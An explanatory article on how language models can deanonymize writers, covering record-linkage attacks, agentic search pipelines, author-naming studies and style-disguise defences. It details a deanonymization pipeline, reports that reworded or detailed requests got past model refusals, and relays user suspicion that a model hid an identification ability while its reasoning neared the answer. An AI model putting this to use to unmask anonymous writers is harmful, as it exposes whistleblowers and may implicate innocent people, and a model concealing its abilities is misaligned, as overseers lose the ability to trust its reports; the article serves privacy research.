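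Occupation is harder to guess precisely. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek were given 50 tweets per person and did worse with narrow occupational categories than with broad ones. Even rough guesses narrow the field quickly when combined, though. A town of 50,000 people might have about 25,000 women, perhaps 1,750 of them in their early thirties. If 1% of those are vets, only 17 or 18 people remain. But each added guess is another chance to be wrong. If each of the four guesses (town, sex, age and job) had an 86% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 55% of the time. Someone would still have to pick out the right vet, and a model that can search the web is useful for that.

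### Robert Galbraith and the courtroom

In July 2013 the *Sunday Times* received a tip that Robert Galbraith, the unknown author of the crime novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*, was J. K. Rowling. At the newspaper's request, the computer scientist Patrick Juola compared the book with a novel by Rowling and novels by three other British women, using word lengths, common words, word pairs and character sequences. Rowling was the most consistent match, and she then admitted writing the book.

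Stylometry succeeded here, but this hardly benefited Rowling, who had wanted to publish without the publicity. The result also depended heavily on the tip. One of the four candidates was bound to come closest, and Juola could not have tested every novelist in Britain. Rowling's admission settled the matter.

Forensic work has a stronger claim to be beneficial, because it can help trace a person who sends threats or clear someone wrongly accused of sending them. But investigators may forget to consider how likely a suspect was to be the writer before they compared styles. Suppose that the style of a threatening letter is 1,000 times as likely if a particular suspect wrote it as if someone else did. If other evidence leaves only two equally likely writers, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect wrote it. If any of 10,000 employees could have written it and nothing else points to the suspect,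 the chance that he did is only about 9%. In that second case, an expert who told a jury only the figure of 1,000 would make the suspect seem almost certainly guilty, although he is probably innocent.

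## Can a model trace an anonymous account to a person?

Someone who has guessed a writer's town, age and job still has to find a record elsewhere that fits only her before they can name her. This is deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous text or account to a person or to another account. Researchers were doing it with databases long before language models, most famously with film ratings.

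### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed, and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It assured subscribers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, which covered only about an eighth of its customers.

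Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Suppose an attacker knows how a colleague rated a few films, and roughly when. The paper's program scores every record by how well it matches what the attacker knows. It weights each film by 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program picks the top record only if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the second. Otherwise it picks none, since the colleague may not be in the data.

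Eight ratings singled out 99% of Netflix records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68%. In a much smaller test on real people, the researchers compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with the Netflix records. Two users each matched a record, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate, but the researchers could not confirm either match. One of the two records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that did not appear in the user's public ratings.

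Language models can now match anonymous records to people without a purpose-built program. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave two models plain instructions and pools of 1,000 Netflix subscribers. Given two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56% to 60% for the older method. Given eight ratings, both models and the older method were right at least 97% of the time. So a model adds little to the older method when the data are plentiful and already in a table.

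A model's advantage is that it can also start from untidy text, such as search logs. Ko and colleagues gave a model with web search 40 search histories from the logs AOL released in 2006, chosen because the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring in them. For ten of the histories, the model named a person whose public records fitted the searches.

### Four stages

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, extended the Netflix design to ordinary posts.

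| Stage | Netflix Prize attack | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Extract clues | Starts with ratings and dates in a table | A model summarises a person's posts |
| Search for candidates | Scores every record by weighted overlap | Embeddings find the summaries closest in meaning |
| Reason over a shortlist | No such stage; takes the top record | A model compares up to 100 candidates and picks the best |
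| Calibrate confidence | Requires a clear lead over the second record | A model rates each match or ranks the matches by plausibility |

Embeddings can search tens of thousands of people with little compute, but they only find people who are broadly similar. The reasoning model needs much more compute per comparison, so the attacker runs it only on the shortlist, where it can detect that a candidate attended a different university from the account's owner. Calibration lets the attacker keep only the most certain matches.

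### True answers without exposing anyone

If a model names the owner of an anonymous account, nobody can check the answer without exposing the owner. Lermen and colleagues therefore used people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names, usernames and personal websites, kept details such as universities and hobbies, and tested whether models could match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages. In other tests, they split a Reddit user's posts in two and treated the halves as separate accounts.

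Both methods make the task easier than it would be in a real case. Someone who links an account to their CV has no reason to avoid mentioning their city or a talk they gave, but a whistleblower has good reason to leave out such details. The team says its edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Split accounts have a similar problem, because a person with a secret second account may use it for entirely different subjects.

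### Results on Hacker News and Reddit

In the first test, a model with web search and no list of candidates tried to name 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two smaller tests on Reddit, it correctly identified 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 90% precision.

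The team argues that a careful attack should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about these users. Even if that is true, its precision could be much lower for ordinary users. If the model made the same 25 mistakes with 338 people who were more guarded, but recognised only 34 of them, its precision would be 58%.

The other tests used all four stages and a fixed pool of candidates. In the LinkedIn test, the attacker starts with a named person and looks for their Hacker News account, as a stalker or an employer might. In the film test, the attacker tries to match people's posts in Reddit's main film forum to their posts in five smaller ones. In the last test, the attacker tries to match users' older Reddit comments to their newer ones, with a year left out in between.

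| Test | Candidates | Older method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit, older to newer comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Reddit, between film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

The older method did very poorly here partly because it had less information. For Hacker News it used a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and for the comments split by time it used only the forums each person had posted in. The film test is a fairer comparison of the matching itself, because both methods received the same titles, estimated ratings and dates.

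Those restrictions also help explain the low recall in the film test. The models had only each person's film reviews to work with, and 48% of users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 99% precision, recall was 1.2% for those users and 17.0% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both. Users who also mentioned their job and town would presumably be much easier to identify.

### What the reasoning stage adds

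In the LinkedIn test, searching by embeddings alone had a recall of 4.4% at 99% precision, and adding the reasoning stage raised it to 45.1%. The size of this tenfold gain depends heavily on the choice of 99%. With 987 people to find, 4.4% is about 43 correct matches, too few to allow even one mistake at that precision. At 98% precision, embeddings alone reached 16.1% recall, which allows about three mistakes, and adding reasoning raised recall to 50.0%. At 90% precision, recall was 26.3% without reasoning and 54.2% with it.

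Reasoning also changed how the system measured confidence. The embedding search used the gap between its two best candidates, while the reasoning model judged each match directly. The gain therefore came from both choosing better matches and deciding better when to abstain. The Reddit test that split comments by time shows the two effects separately. Choosing from a shortlist raised recall at 99% precision only from 16.0% to 20.3%, and ranking the proposed matches against one another then raised it to 38.4%.

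Recall fell slowly as the candidate pool grew. At 90% precision, the full LinkedIn system identified 68.3% of people from a pool of 1,000 candidates and 55.2% from a pool of 89,000. The team projects about 45% for a million candidates, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

### When most people are not in the pool

Every person in these tests had a matching account among the candidates, but a real attacker seldom knows whether a target has one. Suppose an attacker searches a forum for 10,000 named people. If a person has an account there, the attack finds it 45% of the time and picks a wrong one 0.5% of the time. If the person has no account, the attack still picks somebody else's 0.5% of the time.

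Lermen and colleagues give the general formula, here with shorter symbols:

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

*π* is the share of people who have an account in the pool, and *R* is recall. *M* is the rate of wrong matches for people with an account, and *F* is the rate of matches for people without one.

| Share with an account in the pool | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
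|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 0.5 | 50 | About 1% |

In the last row, almost everybody the attack links to an account is the wrong person.

An attacker can respond by accepting only matches with higher confidence. The team reports that its method would still achieve at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, but its test was too small to confirm this. To reach that precision, the attack could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no account. The team tested about 5,000 such people, so it must have seen no false matches at that setting. A test of that size would probably also show none if the true rate were one in 10,000, and precision would then be only about 8%.

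### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their use of AI. The 125 scientists among them each described a recent research project. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 who discussed published work and used a model with web search to look for the publications. The search took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50 per interview.

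Li checked by hand the seven matches that the model rated as very high confidence, and accepted six. Some of the six were to theses, which have one author and so identify the speaker, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities. In the interviews, some speakers doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, which they might not have done under their own names. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

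Lermen and colleagues used a model to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It returned names for 11, and the team rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic record. The remaining nine give a precision of 82%, but the team acknowledges that it can't fully verify this result. A match that passes a human check may still be wrong if two researchers in a small field have similar careers.

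Later attempts on all 1,250 interviews have the same weakness. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, counted 43 matches (3.4%). In nearly all of them, the model named the same person in at least three of four runs. Repetition removes random errors, but a model can make the same mistake every time. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53 matches, but it also accepted cases that pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

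### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that the correct identities were known. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Guesses that the six strongest set-ups labelled high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching.

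Finding the right page was the main obstacle. Once a person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up retrieved the name for only 53% of interviews. On average, the set-ups confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, probably because a professor's university, subject and publications are easy to search for and together fit one person. Because the sample consists of people who had publicised themselves, and the interviews drew on pages that a search engine could find, the overall rate is weak evidence about the general public.

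Telling a model to protect privacy helped only partly. On 143 interviews that at least one set-up had previously solved, the instruction cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it, and 58% of those answers still described the person in detail. Lermen reports in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* that small changes to a request got round refusals. An AI company would also find it hard to detect the attack, because summarising a profile and ranking candidates look like ordinary tasks. Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models, which can be run without any company seeing the requests.

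### How much is content and how much is style

All these systems rely mainly on what people write about. Lermen and colleagues call content their "primary signal". In the Reddit test that split comments by time, the summaries kept facts such as a person's city, job and hobbies but left out common features of tone, so most of the writing style was gone before the search began. The Reddit test therefore shows that an attack can succeed with very little information about style, although none of these experiments measured how much content and style each contribute.

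Zhang and Zhang tested the opposite approach on news articles. Their agent measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, then gives the figures to GPT-4.1 to compare. Given 500 earlier articles by a journalist, it scored 0.827 at recognising that journalist's work, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall. Always answering yes would score 0.67 on the usual version of this measure. Vocabulary statistics alone scored 0.728 and sentence structure alone 0.62. "Semantic" features scored only 0.579, but they measured how positive or subjective an article was, not what it was about, so this doesn't show that content is a poor clue.

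Style was much less useful without a list of suspects. When the agent had to find candidates on the web, the true author was among its 20 candidates for only 1.2% of articles, and the full system identified nobody. When it had a prepared database of journalists, its candidates included the author for 78.1% of articles, but its first guess was right for only 7.8%.

*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, describes DAS, a method that compares texts directly, without summaries. It works like a knockout competition. An embedding search selects up to 2,000 texts, and a model compares them with the anonymous one in groups of ten. Two from each group go through to the next round, until at most 20 remain. DAS runs the competition five times with new groups and adds up the scores.

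One test of DAS used 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Nine volunteers supplied 25 of their own reviews and said whether DAS had found others they had written. Its top five results included at least one in 28% of cases, and its top 20 did in 44%, compared with 0.03% and 0.13% by chance. With only 25 cases, the true figure for the top 20 could plausibly be from about 25% to 65%. On public collections, the top-20 figure was 94% for blogs and 88% for emails.

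The researchers told the model to compare writing style but didn't control for subject. Reviewers tend to receive papers in their own field, so part of DAS's success probably comes from content again. Linking two anonymous reviews doesn't by itself identify the reviewer. But if the reviewer revealed their identity in one, for example by insisting that the authors cite the reviewer's work, the link would also identify them as the writer of the other.

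## Can a model name an author from one text?

Lermen and colleagues gave their models web search or a pool of candidates. A model pretrained on someone's work may need neither. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. It named her. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

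### Piper's test and attempts to repeat it

A chatbot can seem to recognise someone's writing when it has only read their name in their account settings. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) describes trying to rule this out. She used incognito mode with memory switched off, then repeated the test through the API, which lets software developers connect to a model directly. Claude named her each time, including when a friend ran the test on his own computer.

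The column was about political television, and not many people write political columns, so Piper then tried texts less like her published work. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and the essay she had written for her college applications 15 years earlier. ChatGPT named her from the film review and the essay too. The essay is about competitive debating, which Piper admits may have given the models a clue.

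Other writers had similar results. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself "one of the most minor Internet personalities", yet Opus 4.7 reliably named him from two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly mentioned online. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), it took 1,132 words of an unpublished science-fiction novel to identify the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle, and fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers was also identified, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which may have been in the model's training data.

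The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on the essayist Gwern's website lists several more successes. Such reports probably overstate how often the method works, because writers have less to write about when Claude fails to recognise them. One user who counted both successes and failures had four of each, and thought the successes owed more to his subjects than to his style.

A reader of Piper's article suggested that the request itself might point to Piper, who had often asked new models to guess who wrote a passage. This can't explain why Claude named Stevens or McArdle, and Stevens couldn't get his name from the request alone. Account settings did skew another reader's results. He at first got only wrong names from Piper's passage, most of them writers listed in his saved preferences. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

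The method failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. When she pasted in a friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude wrongly named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks people pick up writing habits from those around them. If so, a wrong answer could still lead an investigator to the author's circle of friends and to an innocent person in it.

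### Why did the next model do worse?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, and people who repeated their tests found that it refused more often and guessed worse. It failed every time to name one user whom Opus 4.7 had usually recognised. Another user had to persuade it over four turns before it would guess, and his name was not among its first twenty suggestions, although Opus 4.7 had readily named him from the same article. But Opus 4.8 had not lost the ability altogether, since it had also named him from 500 words of a different, unpublished post.

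Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide its ability to identify authors. They had seen its visible reasoning sometimes come close to the right person before it answered that it didn't know. Others pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on some unrelated tests, such as running a simulated vending business, so it might have become worse at identifying authors as part of a broader decline. A change in the training data, such as more machine-written text, could also have made its guesses worse.

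If the model named authors before post-training and stopped afterwards, trained suppression would be the more likely cause, but only Anthropic can run that comparison on Claude. The users' tests were small, and people testing the same model on the same passages had quite different success rates, so the cause remains unknown.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Anecdotes like these can't show how often a model succeeds. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues measured this on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text and asked it to name the author. The model had no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing, so it could rely only on what it had learned in training. The researchers connected through APIs because, in an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person had written.

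The models could not have memorised who wrote these texts. Some came from peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers, and nobody had ever published the reviewers' names. The rest appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so they were too late to be in its training data. The guarantee is slightly weaker for Claude Fable 5.2, the best performer, which Anthropic released in November. Its pretraining data ended in June, but later training could have included newer text.

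| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | 15,136 | 55% |
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% |
| Published reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% |
| New short stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words (username) | 1,258 | 31% |

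The most striking result is from ICML, a conference with 3,342 reviewers. Someone guessing at random from the full list would be right about once in 3,342 tries, and the models did not have the list. Opus 5.5 named 49% of the reviewers, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, named 5%. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers, had helped run the conference and had ethics approval to use the reviews. He ran this experiment alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews.

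The detector Pangram labelled half of the published reviews as AI-written, which made them poor material for the test. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39% of the others. It did best on 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, naming the reviewer for 78%. Reviewers for these journals tend to be prominent scientists.

In the Reddit test, the model had to give the commenter's username, which anyone reading the comment on the site could already see, so the test exposed nobody. It is a proxy for a more worrying case, in which someone with a well-known account posts something sensitive under a new one. People in that situation may write more carefully or about other things, and the test can't measure how much that would protect them.

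### Who is recognisable

Accuracy on Reddit rose steeply with how much a person posted. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the year to May 2026, compared with 13% for people with 1 to 50 and 2% for people with none. It also identified the writer of all 34 stories by people with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the time for stories by people with no profile there.

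Desai and colleagues think the cause is exposure, meaning how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. They can't check this directly because developers keep that data private. Instead, they gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly named who wrote 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3.

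On Reddit, the familiarity rating was a better predictor than posting activity of whether Opus 5.5 identified an account. In a randomly chosen pair of one identified and one unidentified account, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting activity about 78% of the time. For reviewers, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.31) with how often their names appear near the names of machine-learning conferences in a large public text collection.

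A writer can therefore roughly gauge their risk by asking a chatbot to rate how familiar their name is. A low rating does not guarantee anonymity, though. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for six of 16 *Nature*-family reviews by people it had rated as little known or unknown.

All of this evidence is correlational. People who write a lot online also tend to have unusual specialisms and strong opinions, which might make them identifiable even to a model that had read less of their work. To separate the effect of these traits from the effect of having read more of a person's work, researchers would have to train one model with that person's writing and another without it.

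### More thinking and longer texts

Developers let users choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Desai and colleagues tested several of these settings on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped by the model's own familiarity rating.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Correct at lowest effort | Correct at highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
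| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference for accounts the model already recognised easily, but helped most with those it recognised only weakly. Only 19 accounts were in that group, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that tests at ordinary settings understate what a patient investigator could find out about minor writers.

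Longer texts were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author for four of 29 stories under 500 words and for 13 of 30 over 4,000 words. Length may not be the whole reason, since established authors may find it easier to publish long stories. A very short text can be enough when the model has learned a lot about the writer, as with Piper's 125 words.

### Style, or knowing who works on what

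A model could work out who wrote a paper on an obscure problem from knowing who studies that problem, without recognising anyone's writing. To test this, the researchers took 34 new papers that Pangram had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for two people who work on the subject. In a separate run, they gave it the full text and asked for two likely authors.

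| What Opus 5.5 received | At least one correct author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

The title and abstract were enough for 18 of the 34 papers, and the full text added only eight more, although the researchers conclude that the model needs the full text. The full text also contains more than style, including the authors' references to their own earlier work. Much of the model's success with papers therefore seems to come from knowledge of the field.

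Peer reviews gave a different result. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of 789 reviews when given the review itself, but for only 2% when given the title and abstract of the paper under review instead. Many people are qualified to review a given paper, so the subject alone rules out far fewer candidates. The model could still have recognized reviewers by their arguments or the papers they recommended, rather than by their writing style. The clearest clue was a reviewer's citation of their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of those who did not, but only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation.

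### The reasons a model gives

Models readily explain their guesses, sometimes plausibly. When Fable 5.2 correctly named a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability*, it cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist argument about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. But Claude told Piper that it had recognised her film review partly because people in the effective altruism movement, with which she is associated, famously love the 1942 comedy *To Be or Not to Be*, a claim she doubts.

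The facts in such explanations are usually right. Desai and colleagues had Gemini check 5,414 claims from four models' explanations of the ICML reviews against web searches, and it found support for 96%. But a model may not have used those facts to reach the name. In the part of the study on AI detection, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it mentioned a date before chatbots existed. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more than when they ran the same test twice, so they apparently didn't depend on the dates.

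This matters if someone uses the explanation as evidence. A manager who receives a name with five quoted phrases and a fluent argument may think she has checked the answer, when she has only read a plausible explanation for it.

### Refusals

Models seldom refused to help when used through the API. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on under 2% of documents. Through Claude Code, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The researchers then compared Claude Code and the API on a sample of 500 Reddit comments, using either a one-line question or their usual detailed instructions.

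| Request | Route | Named an account | Named the right account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line question | Claude Code | 34 | 22 |
| One-line question | API | 296 | 157 |
| Detailed instructions | Claude Code | 291 | 145 |
| Detailed instructions | API | 480 | 181 |

The model was right about eight times as often with the detailed instructions and the API as with the one-line question in Claude Code, so a test using only the one-line question would make it seem barely able to identify anyone. The researchers had replaced Claude Code's own instructions with theirs and switched off its tools, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability to identify authors, which is another reason not to read too much into the complaints about Opus 4.8.

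The most common reason given in Fable 5.2's refusals was that naming the wrong person might harm someone. Refusals for Reddit comments rarely mentioned privacy. These explanations may not be the real cause. The refusals could be a habit from post-training, with the reasons produced afterwards. Refusals would protect writers only if they worked on every route, since an investigator can choose the one with the fewest refusals.

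### How much to trust a name

Each model also stated how confident it was. On the public texts (everything except the unpublished reviews), Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Out of 1,000 such texts, it would be right in about 217 of the 250 more confident answers, but in only about 53 of the other 750. An investigator who ignored every answer below 25% confidence would therefore discard most of the errors and keep four-fifths of the correct names.

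Desai and colleagues conclude that anyone who trusts only the best model's confident answers will hardly ever be wrong. This overstates the model's accuracy at the 25% threshold, where about one name in eight is wrong. They also report that only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. That figure is a share of all its answers, most of which were unconfident, so the error rate among its confident answers is higher.

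Other models' confidence is much less reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average and right 5% of the time. When its stated confidence was at least 25%, it was right in 7% of cases. A company that wanted to keep a complaint on its own computers might well choose an open-weight model like this one, which would often name the wrong person with unwarranted confidence.

Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on its answer. Fable 5.2 judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times each and gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. It was right about 310 of those and wrong about the other 94.

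### Reviewers, whistleblowers and chatbot users

Academic reviewers may be most at risk at present, because they write for a living and much of their work is online. Conferences send reviews to researchers whose papers they reject, and some of those researchers will later review, hire or fund the reviewer. An angry author also knows the field and can dismiss any implausible name a model suggests. The ICML reviewers wrote in 2020, when no model could have identified them from a review, and what many of them have published since has probably made their old reviews easier to trace. People who write anonymously today face the same risk from future models.

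Most whistleblowers, such as a nurse who reports unsafe staffing, have probably published little, and a model can't recall writing it wasn't trained on. Piper expects that within a year or two companies will be able to paste an anonymous employer review into a model and learn who wrote it. Models are improving quickly, and Fable 5.2 named almost twice as many Reddit accounts as Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. But that improvement was among people with some public writing, and Fable 5.2 still failed nearly every time on people with almost none. The greater danger for the nurse is that her employer can compare the report with her emails and a staff list.

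When a well-known writer asks a chatbot about an illness in incognito mode, leaving out her name no longer ensures anonymity. Piper now assumes that Claude can work out who she is within a few exchanges. The experiments only tested what models answer when someone asks them to name an author, so they don't show that a model identifies users unprompted or treats them differently because of it.

Naming the wrong author can do as much damage as naming the right one. If a model attributes a leaked memo to an employee who had nothing to do with it, her denial proves little, because the real author would deny it too. The people most likely to be wrongly named are those who are well represented in the model's training data and write like someone who isn't, as when Claude named Piper instead of her friend.

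Someone could also cause such a mistake on purpose. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that person's style. For 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that the model rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the target. The same model wrote and attributed the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader, but they could still mislead an employer who relies on a model to identify the author.

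## What can a writer do to stay anonymous?

An anonymous writer has to hide both how they write and what they write about. Removing names does neither. Suppose that a nurse drafts this post:

> Honestly?? I've told Karen Doyle three times – three! – that Ward 6 at St Brannock's can't run on two nurses whilst the roof's being done. I didn't leave the lifeboats for this.

Software that strips out names would leave this:

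> Honestly?? I've told [NAME] three times – three! – that [WARD] at [HOSPITAL] can't run on two nurses whilst the roof's being done. I didn't leave the lifeboats for this.

Both the style and the details of a nurse's anonymous post could identify her. Her manager could find the same double question mark, number repeated between dashes and "whilst" in her emails. Someone with no sample of her writing could still look for a hospital with roof repairs and a nurse who used to crew a lifeboat. Rewriting the post in flat official prose would hide her habits but leave those details in. If she cut the details but kept her phrasing, a stranger would have little to search for, but her manager might still recognise her.

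### Disguise by hand

People can disguise their writing style without software. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012), 45 people each supplied at least 6,500 words of their formal writing and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. In the second, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an extract from *The Road*. The whole task took about an hour.

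The researchers then used three attribution programs to try to identify the authors. On the disguised passages, two did no better than chance and the third did only somewhat better. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, depending on the method. People had mostly used shorter words and sentences.

The experiment overstated the effect because it had no control group. The researchers had measured the programs' normal accuracy on people's existing documents, and each person's documents were often about the same subject. The disguised passages were all about neighbourhoods, so accuracy would probably have fallen even if nobody had disguised anything. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the test with 65 new people and randomly assigned some of them to write normally. With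 ten candidates, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the program identified the right author for about 40% of the normal passages and 20% of the disguised or imitative ones.

So an hour's effort roughly halved the risk. But a manager who trusted such a program to pick the writer from ten suspects would now accuse the wrong person four times in five, so disguise protects the writer partly by shifting suspicion onto her colleagues.

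Translating a text into another language and back also changes its style. In the 2012 study, this made identifying the author only a little less accurate and often garbled the meaning. The replication used newer translation software, which mostly kept the meaning and hid authors better. But the misspelling "optomistic" remained after translation into German and back, and it could help identify a writer who always spells the word that way. A whistleblower would also need software that works offline, since an online translator receives the whole text.

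Neither experiment used a modern language model as the attacker, and a model could also make use of the lifeboat.

### Rewriting with a model

A model can disguise a writer's style faster than the writer can. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts from their study so that the author's style was harder to identify but the content and meaning stayed the same. They made two versions of each text and asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon itself to name the author.

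| Texts | Model naming the author | Correct before rewriting | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | Both | About 41% | About 15% |
| Published reviews | Both | 21–24% | About 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| New stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| New papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The largest drop was for the private reviews, but only six people wrote them, so it may not be typical. Rewriting hardly protected the papers, which is unsurprising because Opus 5.5 could often name an author from the title and abstract alone. It also did little to protect well-known writers. Of 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers didn't try Claude Fable 5.2, the best model at naming authors, on the rewritten texts, so the remaining risk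 is probably higher than these figures suggest.

A writer who uses a hosted model to disguise her style gives her draft to an AI company. She could avoid that by running a small open-weight model on her own computer. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. The model described the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in five samples of a person's writing, then rewrote other texts by the same person to suppress those habits. On posts by ten bloggers, a classifier's score for identifying the writer fell from 66 out of 100 to 26, compared with 37 after an ordinary paraphrase.

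Describing the writer's habits to the model seems to add little privacy. When the researchers told the model only to write neutrally, the score fell to 24, although the text lost slightly more of its content. A different small model that received descriptions of the writers' habits kept closer to the original meaning but only lowered the score to 49, so some of the apparent disguise probably comes from lost content. An attacker can also adapt by training on rewritten text. On Google reviews by nine people, rewriting cut the score from 77 to 21, but a classifier retrained on rewritten reviews got back up to 35.

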